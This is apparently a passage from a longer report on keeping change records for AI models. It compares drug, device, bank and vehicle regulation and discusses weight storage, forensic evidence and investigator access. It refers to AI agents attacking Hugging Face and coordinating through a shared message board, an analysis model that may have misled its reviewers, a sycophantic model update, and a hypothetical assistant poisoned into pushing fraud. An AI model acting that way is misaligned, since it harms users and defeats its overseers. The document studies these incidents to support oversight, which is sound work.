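Regulators of medicines, banks and vehicles have dealt with changing software and models for longer than AI regulators have. A US rule on electronic records, used mainly by drug and device makers, protects the records themselves. Rules for medical devices and vehicles control changes to the product, and US bank guidance covers how banks manage their models.

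### Keeping the earlier entry

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to keep, such as the record of how a factory made a batch of tablets. Its main technical section, *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever someone creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record, and the FDA may review and copy the trail.

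If a technician entered a test result as 4.1 and later corrected it to 4.7, an ordinary spreadsheet would show only 4.7, but a system that follows Part 11 would keep both numbers and the time of each entry. If the bank manager in the earlier example had changed "two-week" to "two-month" in such a system, an investigator could have read both versions.

Part 11 relies on restricted access and on software that can detect altered records. It does not require a hash chain or an outside copy of the latest hash, so someone with full control of the database might still rewrite an entry and its trail together. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, reports that the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the audit-trail provisions, though companies must still meet the record-keeping duties in other FDA rules.

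If a developer applied the ban on obscuring earlier information to model weights as well as log entries, it would have to save the previous version every time it replaced a deployed model, unless it had to destroy that version to meet a deletion requirement.

### Approving a device's updates in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that the maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make any change consistent with the plan without a new application.

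The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, including the scores a new version must reach. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. It covers both manual updates and those that software makes automatically, which are known as continuous learning.

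In the invented example below, a company sells software that checks head scans for bleeding so that radiologists can read the urgent ones first. The FDA-authorised version detected 92% of bleeds and raised a false alarm on 10% of scans without bleeding.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on scans from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The design and the medical purpose stay the same. |
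| Modification protocol | Test on 400 scans with bleeding and 1,000 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Find at least 92% of bleeds overall and 90% in patients over 80. Raise false alarms on no more than 10% of scans without bleeding. |
| Impact assessment | Benefit: radiologists waste less time. Risk: the new version misses small bleeds. Mitigation: a radiologist still reads every scan, and the company can restore the old version within an hour. |

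The company retrains the model, and the new version finds 376 of the 400 bleeds (94%) and raises 70 false alarms (7%), both better than before. But it finds only 51 of the 60 bleeds in patients over 80 (85%), so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company adds more scans of older patients and retrains. The next version finds 374 bleeds overall, including 55 of the 60 in patients over 80, and raises 75 false alarms. This meets the plan's requirements, so the company can release it without another application.

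If the company later wants the software to detect strokes caused by blood clots as well, the plan would not cover that change, because it would alter the software's medical purpose. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. The FDA points out that makers must document even small changes that would not require authorisation.

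The audit trail for such a plan should include the versions that failed and show which test cases the company had used before. A version that really finds only 88% of bleeds in older patients would still find at least 54 of 60, and so pass the 90% test, about 41% of the time. If the company tried three such versions, each on a fresh set of 60 cases, the chance that at least one would pass is 79%. If it reused the same cases, it might choose a version that just happens to do well on them.

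It also matters which version each update is compared with. If the plan let each update score up to one percentage point below the previous version, five updates could lower the share of bleeds found from 92% to 87% without breaking the plan. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the authorised version, prevents this. Under US law, a company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must likewise compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan.

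### Bank models after the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and it was the standard text on bank models in the United States for fifteen years. It told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. It also told them to have people who had not built a model validate it, and validate it again after material changes. Banks were to log all changes to a model's code so that auditors could check them.

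On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the withdrawn guidance, which also includes the OCC's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main ideas but is less strict. It describes an inventory of models in use or under development as common industry practice, and no longer mentions retired models. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, though a bank with an urgent need may use it before validation with extra limits or monitoring. How often a bank revalidates a model depends partly on how often and how extensively the model changes. The revised guidance also drops the sentence about logging every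 code change.

Both losses matter to an investigator. A complaint often concerns a model that the bank has since replaced, and an inventory that omits retired models may have no record of it.

The new guidance still includes "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. The *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, from the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the new approach as more proportionate and less prescriptive. According to the guidance, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. That is reasonable for a small bank, but it makes the record more important. If validators report to the same manager as the developers, an investigator needs to see what the validators objected to and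 what happened next.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

One passage, which would suit the mortgage adapter well, says a bank that customises a supplier's model should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments as part of validation. But a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the document because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the exclusion and says the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. A US bank that fine-tuned a chatbot in May 2026 therefore had no current model risk guidance written for that chatbot, although it could still use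 the principles as a guide.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative models and agents ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises how the framework treats changes. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for, what data and tools it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank's inventory may link this description to the system's provenance and owner. The bank may also reassess the risk of each use when a material change occurs.

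The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, so an examiner may ask for a change record, but the framework does not require the bank to have one. The framework also does not define a material change by computing power. The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

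According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Vehicle software and its identification numbers

Outside the United States, many countries use type approval for vehicles. An authority checks an example of a new model, and the manufacturer may then sell others built to the same specification. A software update can make cars already on the road differ from the one the authority checked. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, deals with this problem. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

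The regulation uses an identifier, the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, Regulation No. 79 covers steering, so an R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's steering approval. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic port. Some manufacturers do not store the identifier in the car and must declare the software versions to the authority instead.

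Suppose version 3.2 of a steering program has the number R79-04. Version 3.3 makes the program start faster without affecting anything the authority approved, so cars with either version show R79-04. Version 3.4 makes the car steer itself back into its lane with more force. If the authority has to extend the approval to cover this, the manufacturer must issue a new number, such as R79-05.

The number alone therefore does not identify the software, much as the name "deepseek-chat" did not identify a set of weights. The manufacturer must also keep an auditable register of every software version each number covers, before and after an update, with hashes or other data that can reveal alterations. An investigator who read R79-04 from a car would look up the versions listed under that number, then check which one the car had.

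For every update, including the faster start, the manufacturer has to record:

- its purpose
- which systems it might affect, and which of them have type approval
- whether it affects their compliance, and whether the manufacturer sought a new approval
- which vehicles should receive it, and whether it is compatible with them
- how to install it safely
- confirmation that it passed its tests

This list has an advantage over the duties in several AI laws, which cover only "relevant" or "substantial" changes, because the manufacturer must record its assessment even when it decides that an update does not affect the approval. If version 3.3 later turns out to have changed the steering, an investigator can see that someone assessed the update and what they concluded.

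The authority also inspects the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years, so it has a reason to check the records before anything goes wrong.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who keeps the record | What triggers an entry | How long it lasts | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | The company that must keep the underlying record | Someone creates, modifies or deletes that record | At least as long as the underlying record | The FDA, which may also copy it |
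| Device with an authorised change plan | The device maker | A change to the device, whether or not it needs authorisation | Generally the device's expected lifetime, and at least two years from its release | The FDA |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | The bank | No fixed trigger; the bank decides | No set period | Bank examiners |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The vehicle manufacturer | Every software update for a vehicle type | At least ten years after production ends, for material inspected at approval; no separate period for each update's entry | The approval authority and its technical service |

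In all three sectors, the regulated company keeps its own record. The sectors differ mainly in who decides whether a change needs an entry. Vehicle manufacturers have the least freedom, because every update needs an entry, and banks have the most.

The retention periods also suit different products. A car may stay on the road for twenty years. A retention period that starts when production ends partly accounts for this, unlike the period in the EU AI rules, which starts at launch.

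### Where the analogy fails

These regimes work because the product has a defined purpose. The scan software does one task, and the maker can test it on scans like those it will process in hospitals. If a device makes no errors of a given kind in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate of that error is below about 0.1%. The same calculation works for a chatbot, but only for the kinds of questions in the test. Users of a general-purpose model can ask about anything, so no test sample can cover all their future questions.

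The effects of a change are also harder to contain in a language model. A car's manufacturer can list the systems that an update might affect because the steering program and the radio are largely separate. A language model uses the same weights to write code, discuss mortgages and respond to people in distress. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions also changed. An accurate change record would therefore often have to list all of a model's uses as possibly affected.

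Even a narrow device can behave in ways its maker didn't expect, as the scan software did with older patients. But the software outputs only a single judgement about bleeding, so it can be wrong in only a few ways.

Another problem with bank guidance, Nagaraj points out, is that it assumes the model in production is the one the bank validated, which is untrue of a model that keeps learning. The FDA's plans, by contrast, can cover continuous learning, provided the maker can say in advance how the software may change.

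The agencies said they excluded generative AI from the 2026 guidance because it is novel and changing rapidly. They did not say that validation was useless for it. Under the OCC's November framework, some model risk principles may be instructive, with adjustments for models that change often or give varying answers. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, describes banks hurrying to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots.

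### Limits and validation for general-purpose models

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools they can use. This is largely right for companies that deploy a general-purpose model for one job. For example, a bank can write a change plan for its mortgage assistant because the assistant has a fixed purpose, even if the underlying model does not.

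Such a plan might allow the bank to retrain the adapter on answers written by its advisers, as long as the base model stays the same. The adapter would have to advise against at least 95% of unsuitable loans in the test. The adapter in the earlier example advised against only 91%, so it would have failed despite giving more correct answers overall. The head of mortgage lending could still have approved the pilot, but only as an exception with its own reasons and conditions, not by deciding after seeing the results that 91% was good enough.

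The developer of the base model cannot write a plan for every use, but it can commit to limits on particular behaviours, such as how often the model helps with a dangerous request, flatters users or invents a source. These limits would stop the developer from moving the threshold after a bad result, especially if it put the plan's hash in a transparency log before training began. Meeting them would not show that an update was safe in general.

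OpenAI's existing tests did not cover sycophancy, so a plan built from them would have allowed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Under a rule based on effective challenge, the expert testers who had doubts could have held the release until someone answered their concerns in writing.

Independent validation of this sort can also work for a model with many purposes. A validator can look for behaviour that nobody thought to put in the plan, and can test the model on subjects far from the training data. The validator needs access to the old and new weights, time to test before release, and enough authority to delay the release. The change record should name the validators and include any objections that the developer overruled.

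The record-keeping rules transfer even more easily because they do not require anyone to predict what an update will do. Even the developer of a very general model can preserve earlier entries, keep a register of the weights behind each public model name, and record its assessment of every modification. An API could also return a version identifier with each answer, like the number in a car. The identifier would only be the provider's claim, but an investigator could check it against the register and the servers' own logs.

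Change plans are harder to transfer because an outsider has to approve them. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the maker can use it, and can reject one that is too loose. A developer that writes and approves its own plan could permit "improvements to helpfulness" and set a minimum score that any update would pass. For a high-risk use, a regulator or independent auditor should therefore approve the plan. Any modification outside the plan should need a full review before release, as it would for a medical device.

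## Storing the records and opening them to investigators

Developers often delete old checkpoints to save space, though storing them costs little compared with training a large model. Giving outsiders access is harder, because the files can contain trade secrets, private conversations and details that would help an attacker.

### What it costs to keep the weights

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each. One checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes (TB), and a hundred take up 200 TB. A checkpoint that can restart training also includes AdamW's two running averages, usually at four bytes each per weight, and often a more precise four-byte copy of the weights. Together, these add 12 bytes per weight, so the full checkpoint takes up 14 TB.

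Adapters are tiny by comparison. A rank-16 adapter for one 16,384 by 16,384 grid of weights has 16 × (16,384 + 16,384) = 524,288 numbers, or about 1 megabyte. An adapter for 400 such grids takes up about 420 megabytes.

The large cloud companies have long charged a little over $20 per terabyte per month for storage that returns a file immediately. Their slowest archives, which can take a day or two to return a file, cost about $1. The table uses these round figures.

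| What the developer stores | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, weights only | 2 TB | $480 | $24 |
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 200 TB | $48,000 | $2,400 |
| 100 checkpoints, ready to restart | 1,400 TB | $336,000 | $16,800 |
| 1,000 adapters | 0.42 TB | $100 | $5 |

Keeping a second copy in another place doubles these figures, and security and retrieval cost extra. The total is still modest for a company that can train such a model. The outside researchers who examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, which is more than a year of standard storage would cost for all hundred restartable checkpoints.

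Text costs even less to store. If the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for security incidents averaged 10,000 tokens at four bytes each, they would take up about 19 TB and cost about $4,600 a year in standard storage.

Cost is therefore a poor reason to delete the weights of a model that people have used, but a better reason to delete checkpoints when a developer saves them very often. Saving a restartable checkpoint every hour for 56 days would produce 1,344 checkpoints totaling almost 19,000 TB, which would cost about $4.5 million a year to keep in standard storage. The developer would have to delete most of them or move them to an archive.

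### Full copies, differences and hashes

A developer can save space by storing only what changed between two checkpoints, but this works only if most of the stored numbers stayed the same. In a model with a trillion weights, each change takes seven bytes to record: five for the weight's position and two for its new value. If an update changed 5% of the stored numbers, the list of changes would take up 350 gigabytes, about a sixth of a full checkpoint. If it changed more than about 29%, the list would be larger than the checkpoint.

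A difference is also useless without the version it was computed from. If a developer stores one full checkpoint and 50 successive differences, damage to the first difference makes all the later versions unrecoverable. Saving a full copy every ten versions or so would limit the loss.

A hash takes up almost no space, but nobody can rebuild a file from it. The hash of a deleted checkpoint is still worth keeping, because a copy of the checkpoint may turn up in a backup or on a researcher's machine, and investigators could use the hash to check whether the copy is genuine. The investigators' needs described earlier suggest the following division.

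| How to keep it | Items |
|---|---|
| Full copy | Every deployed version, including quantised ones; the weights just before each change; checkpoints from the start of each training stage and at regular intervals; datasets, reward models, grading code and scored answers; prompts and settings |
| Difference from a saved parent | Adapters, model edits, and updates that leave most stored numbers unchanged |
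| Recipe and hash | Merges and conversions that the developer never deployed, if a trial rerun produced the same hash |
| Hash only | Surplus checkpoints, and data that the developer must erase (with a keyed hash) |

Deployed quantised versions belong in the first row even though a developer could usually recreate them. A 4-bit copy of the trillion-weight model takes up only half a terabyte, and the conversion software may no longer run in ten years. For the same reason, the developer should archive the tokenizer and serving software with the weights.

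### Promises to keep old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to particular ones, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users.

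Anthropic's promise is useful to investigators, but it covers only finished models. It does not commit the company to keeping training checkpoints, datasets or scored answers, so an investigator might be able to confirm that an old model had a fault but not find its source. It is also unclear whether "significant internal use" would include a research prototype that a company only trained and tested, like the main model in OpenAI's incident. A week after disclosing the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" that model. The weights therefore still existed, but OpenAI did not say in the update how long it would keep them.

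An outside auditor could check that a developer has kept a model's weights as promised without receiving all of them. The developer would give the auditor the root of a Merkle tree built from pieces of the weights file, and each year the auditor would check 100 randomly chosen pieces against it. If 5% of the file had gone missing, the chance that all 100 pieces would still be there is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The auditor could do the check on the developer's premises to keep those pieces secret too.

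### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with memory and ending with archived disks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order for AI systems.

| Order | Evidence | What it takes to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, including activations | Instruments installed before the incident |
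| 2 | The full text given to the model, including prompts and retrieved documents | Logging when the request arrived |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Network capture running at the time |
| 4 | Main memory of the serving machines | A memory copy, which current tools interpret poorly |
| 5 | Serving logs | Usually easy if logging was on |
| 6 | The retrieval store | A snapshot before its documents change |
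| 7 | Agents' saved actions and memory | Software that recorded them |
| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Access to the developer's files |
| 9 | Training data, code and lineage | Access to the original developer's files |

The people who first notice harm can usually obtain only the items in the middle of this list. Those at the top are often gone before anyone starts to investigate. The developer holds those at the bottom, which are often the best evidence of where a fault came from.

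Logging inputs should take priority over logging activations. If the developer saved the exact weights, the full input and the serving software, an investigator can rerun the request and recalculate the activations, apart from small rounding differences, but nobody can reconstruct a lost input this way. For an agent, the log also needs the results that each tool returned, because a website or database may give a different answer later.

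The order also understates the risk to weights. Files on disk don't decay, but a cleanup program may delete every checkpoint older than 30 days. After an incident, staff should therefore start by suspending automatic deletion, which takes minutes. They can then copy the inputs and logs, take a snapshot of the retrieval store, agents' memory and settings, and hash the weights and adapters in service. They should also lock the parent checkpoints, the training data and anything else they are legally required to preserve.

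Repairs can destroy evidence before anyone has recognised the incident. In early July 2026 OpenAI dealt with a compromised server that supplied software packages to its test machines. OpenAI's agents had been using the server to leave one another messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that rebuilding the server cleared those messages before the leaders of the response knew how significant they were. The company's technical report adds that staff had preserved the old server's storage when they took it offline. That was the right precaution, because it kept the evidence available to people who might later understand it.

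Other gaps came from how OpenAI had recorded the activity. The transcripts that outside researchers received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which would have taken a few bytes each to store. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the limits on time and computing. METR explains that the researchers had to estimate them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

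### One incident, three conclusions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by what they can access. White-box access includes the weights, training data and records of how the developer made the model. Grey-box access includes a deployed system's logs, prompts, retrieval store and settings, but not the weights. Black-box access includes only the system's inputs and outputs. Real cases often mix these levels. For example, an investigator may have the weights but not the training data.

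In an invented example, a financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a false document in the retrieval store, malicious instructions in the input, a model update, or a weakness in the checks on transactions.

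The firm has grey-box access. It replays requests and finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. Its logs show that the transaction checks ran as configured. These findings make two explanations less likely. However, the firm cannot examine the model, so it reports its account of what happened in deployment with medium confidence.

The model's provider has white-box access and uses training-data attribution to link the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. It reports this with high confidence. An outside regulator has only transcripts and the version names that others reported. The regulator builds a substitute model and shows that the harmful advice was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the cause was in the weights or in the input. By then the provider has also updated the model. The regulator therefore has low confidence in its conclusion.

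The example shows well how access limits a conclusion, but "high confidence" is generous for the provider's finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that attribution is often approximate, and their provider does not confirm the result with an ablation. The provider also has an interest in the result, though its finding is more believable because it faulted its own training data. If it had blamed the firm's retrieval store, the firm would want someone else to examine the same weights and data.

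The regulator lacks a reliable link between each harmful answer and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this link "model version attestation". If the provider had returned a signed version identifier with every answer and saved the old weights, the regulator could at least have asked to test the right model. They also propose a workflow based on these access levels, but nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

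### What to report and what to hold ready

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan make a more detailed proposal for agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They separate what a developer should put in an incident report from what it should keep and give investigators on request. The first report can then be short, but the developer would still have to keep the rest of the information.

They start from possible causes and work back to the records needed to test them. Some causes lie in the system, such as its training data, learning methods, system prompt or the software around the model. Others lie in its circumstances, such as an unclear task or a broken tool. The rest are errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, which usually result from the first two kinds of cause.

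Suppose a shop's AI support agent normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. One day the order database receives too many requests and refuses some of them, so the agent gives those customers generic advice. An investigator who sees only the conversations might think the model was careless and recommend retraining it, even though nothing was wrong with it. To find the cause, the investigator needs the database's error message.

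Ezell and his co-authors therefore ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the system's tools. Activity logs include the agent's written reasoning, which public incident databases usually lack because companies contribute voluntarily and consider that reasoning sensitive. The documentation should include change logs. In the shop example, a change log might show that engineers had lowered the database's request limit that morning, or that a new version of the agent had started making twice as many requests.

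When a fault begins suddenly, a change log gives investigators a list of possible causes. Its entries for tools, prompts, software and weights should use one time zone. Otherwise an investigator may conclude that a change came after a fault it caused.

If the developer's records are missing, someone else may have copies. Staeves and colleagues point out that companies often share or sell data about users, so a third party may still have what the developer deleted. A data supplier may also have the original version of a training set. Investigators can use these copies only if they know the copies exist, so the change record should name the suppliers.

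### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research is an example of the access a developer has agreed to give. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July 2026, then invited them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August.

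The agreement listed seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The researchers were also not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. The agreement left out several of METR's own root-cause questions, including how the behaviour arose in training.

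OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. METR and Redwood took no payment but accepted free computing credits. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request data. They also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI said the model was unavailable even to its own researchers.

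The researchers got a much more complete set of transcripts through their later visits. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so with a keyword search. The researchers picked 15 messages about the attack from the message board and could find the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search. The company then supplied a broader set, which the researchers believe included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could estimate this because they had both the message board and the transcripts as separate records of the same events. An investigator who receives only transcripts selected by the developer can't check for missing ones this way.

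The volume of material also limited what three people could verify. Most transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even at 2 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2 billion words, which would take one person more than 60 working years to read. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, for much of the analysis. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Access terms should let investigators use a model from another developer, on a secure machine if necessary.

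### Redactions and independence

OpenAI agreed that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their published report. It also limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

The report begins by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions, except where noted. This lets the researchers reveal that something important is missing without revealing what it is. But the statement covers only their conclusions on the agreed questions. The report notes, for example, that OpenAI removed information about how it trained and used the main model, which someone looking for the root cause would need.

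METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its researchers also acknowledge in their report that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their findings.

In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, some readers thought the terms too restrictive. One complained that the team was far too small, the dates were too narrow, and the researchers apparently could not run ablations. Another argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it and decide whether to invite its authors again. That reader praised the researchers' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and that the result was much better than having only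 the company's account.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, compared the terms with those in older industries. The institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* quotes Khlaaf as saying that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

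OpenAI says the investigation was independent. In July, it said that METR and Redwood would publish the terms themselves and that their work would inform OpenAI's own technical report. The researchers did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the specific prompt the company had given the agents, and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about the omission.

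The researchers' analysis can fairly be called independent, because they chose their methods and wrote their own conclusions. Their working conditions were not independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, held the data and controlled what they could publish. Locking away the main model was a reasonable emergency measure, but it would have been better to let investigators test it later on an isolated machine.

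Public authorities can demand records without being invited to investigate. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams. Such an agency could keep specialist staff and set the scope of its own investigations, so investigators would no longer depend on being invited.

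### Keeping secrets without hiding evidence

On-site inspection is the most obvious way to protect trade secrets, because the weights and data never leave the developer. It worked at OpenAI, but it made later checking difficult. The researchers added some examples after their last visit, when they could no longer consult the transcripts, and they had lost track of which agent wrote one of the quotations. A developer should save the exact dataset that investigators used and let them return to it until they publish, and again if someone disputes their findings.

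Investigators should be more restrained with personal data, since users' conversations may include medical or financial details. They could first run a classifier inside the developer's systems and open only the conversations it flags. They should also open a random sample of the others to check what it missed. If they find no missed cases in a sample of 300 from a million unflagged conversations, there could still be up to about 10,000, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 would lower that limit to about 1,000. An investigator who agrees to read fewer conversations should report how much uncertainty this leaves.

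Change records can also help attackers by revealing the phrase that triggers a backdoor, a dangerous request that a model still answers, or where a company stores its weights. A developer can reasonably delay publishing such details until it has fixed the problem. OpenAI reported the first flaw in its package server to the software's maker on 6 July, weeks before publishing its technical report. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold details from the public, but not from investigators who work under confidentiality rules.

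A tiered system would give each group the evidence it needs.

| Who | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Dates, the versions involved and their hashes, a plain account of the relevant changes, and the general reason for each redaction |
| Businesses that use the model | The same, plus the version and settings behind their own service at any given time |
| Regulators | Full change records, test results and the latest hash of the log |
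| Investigators on site | The ability to run the weights and saved checkpoints, with training data and unredacted transcripts |

The developer could propose redactions but should not have the final say on them. A neutral reviewer who has read the full report could decide. The investigators could then publish a hash of the full report and leave a sealed copy of the report with the reviewer in case a court later asks for it.

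Tiers and inspections do not help if the developer deletes its files or goes out of business. With escrow, a neutral organisation holds an encrypted copy and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order or a serious incident. To make theft harder, the developer, the escrow holder and a regulator could each keep one part of the key, with any two parts enough to open the file. If each part independently had a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least two being stolen would be about 0.03%. The regulator and escrow holder could still open the file if the developer refused to help.

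Escrow creates another copy to protect, and depositing every checkpoint would be excessive. A sensible deposit for a widely used model would be each deployed version, its immediate parent, the software needed to run them and the change records that connect them. The escrow holder should check the hashes on arrival and, about once a year, have the developer start a deposited model on an isolated machine. Otherwise an investigator might find years later that nobody can run the model.
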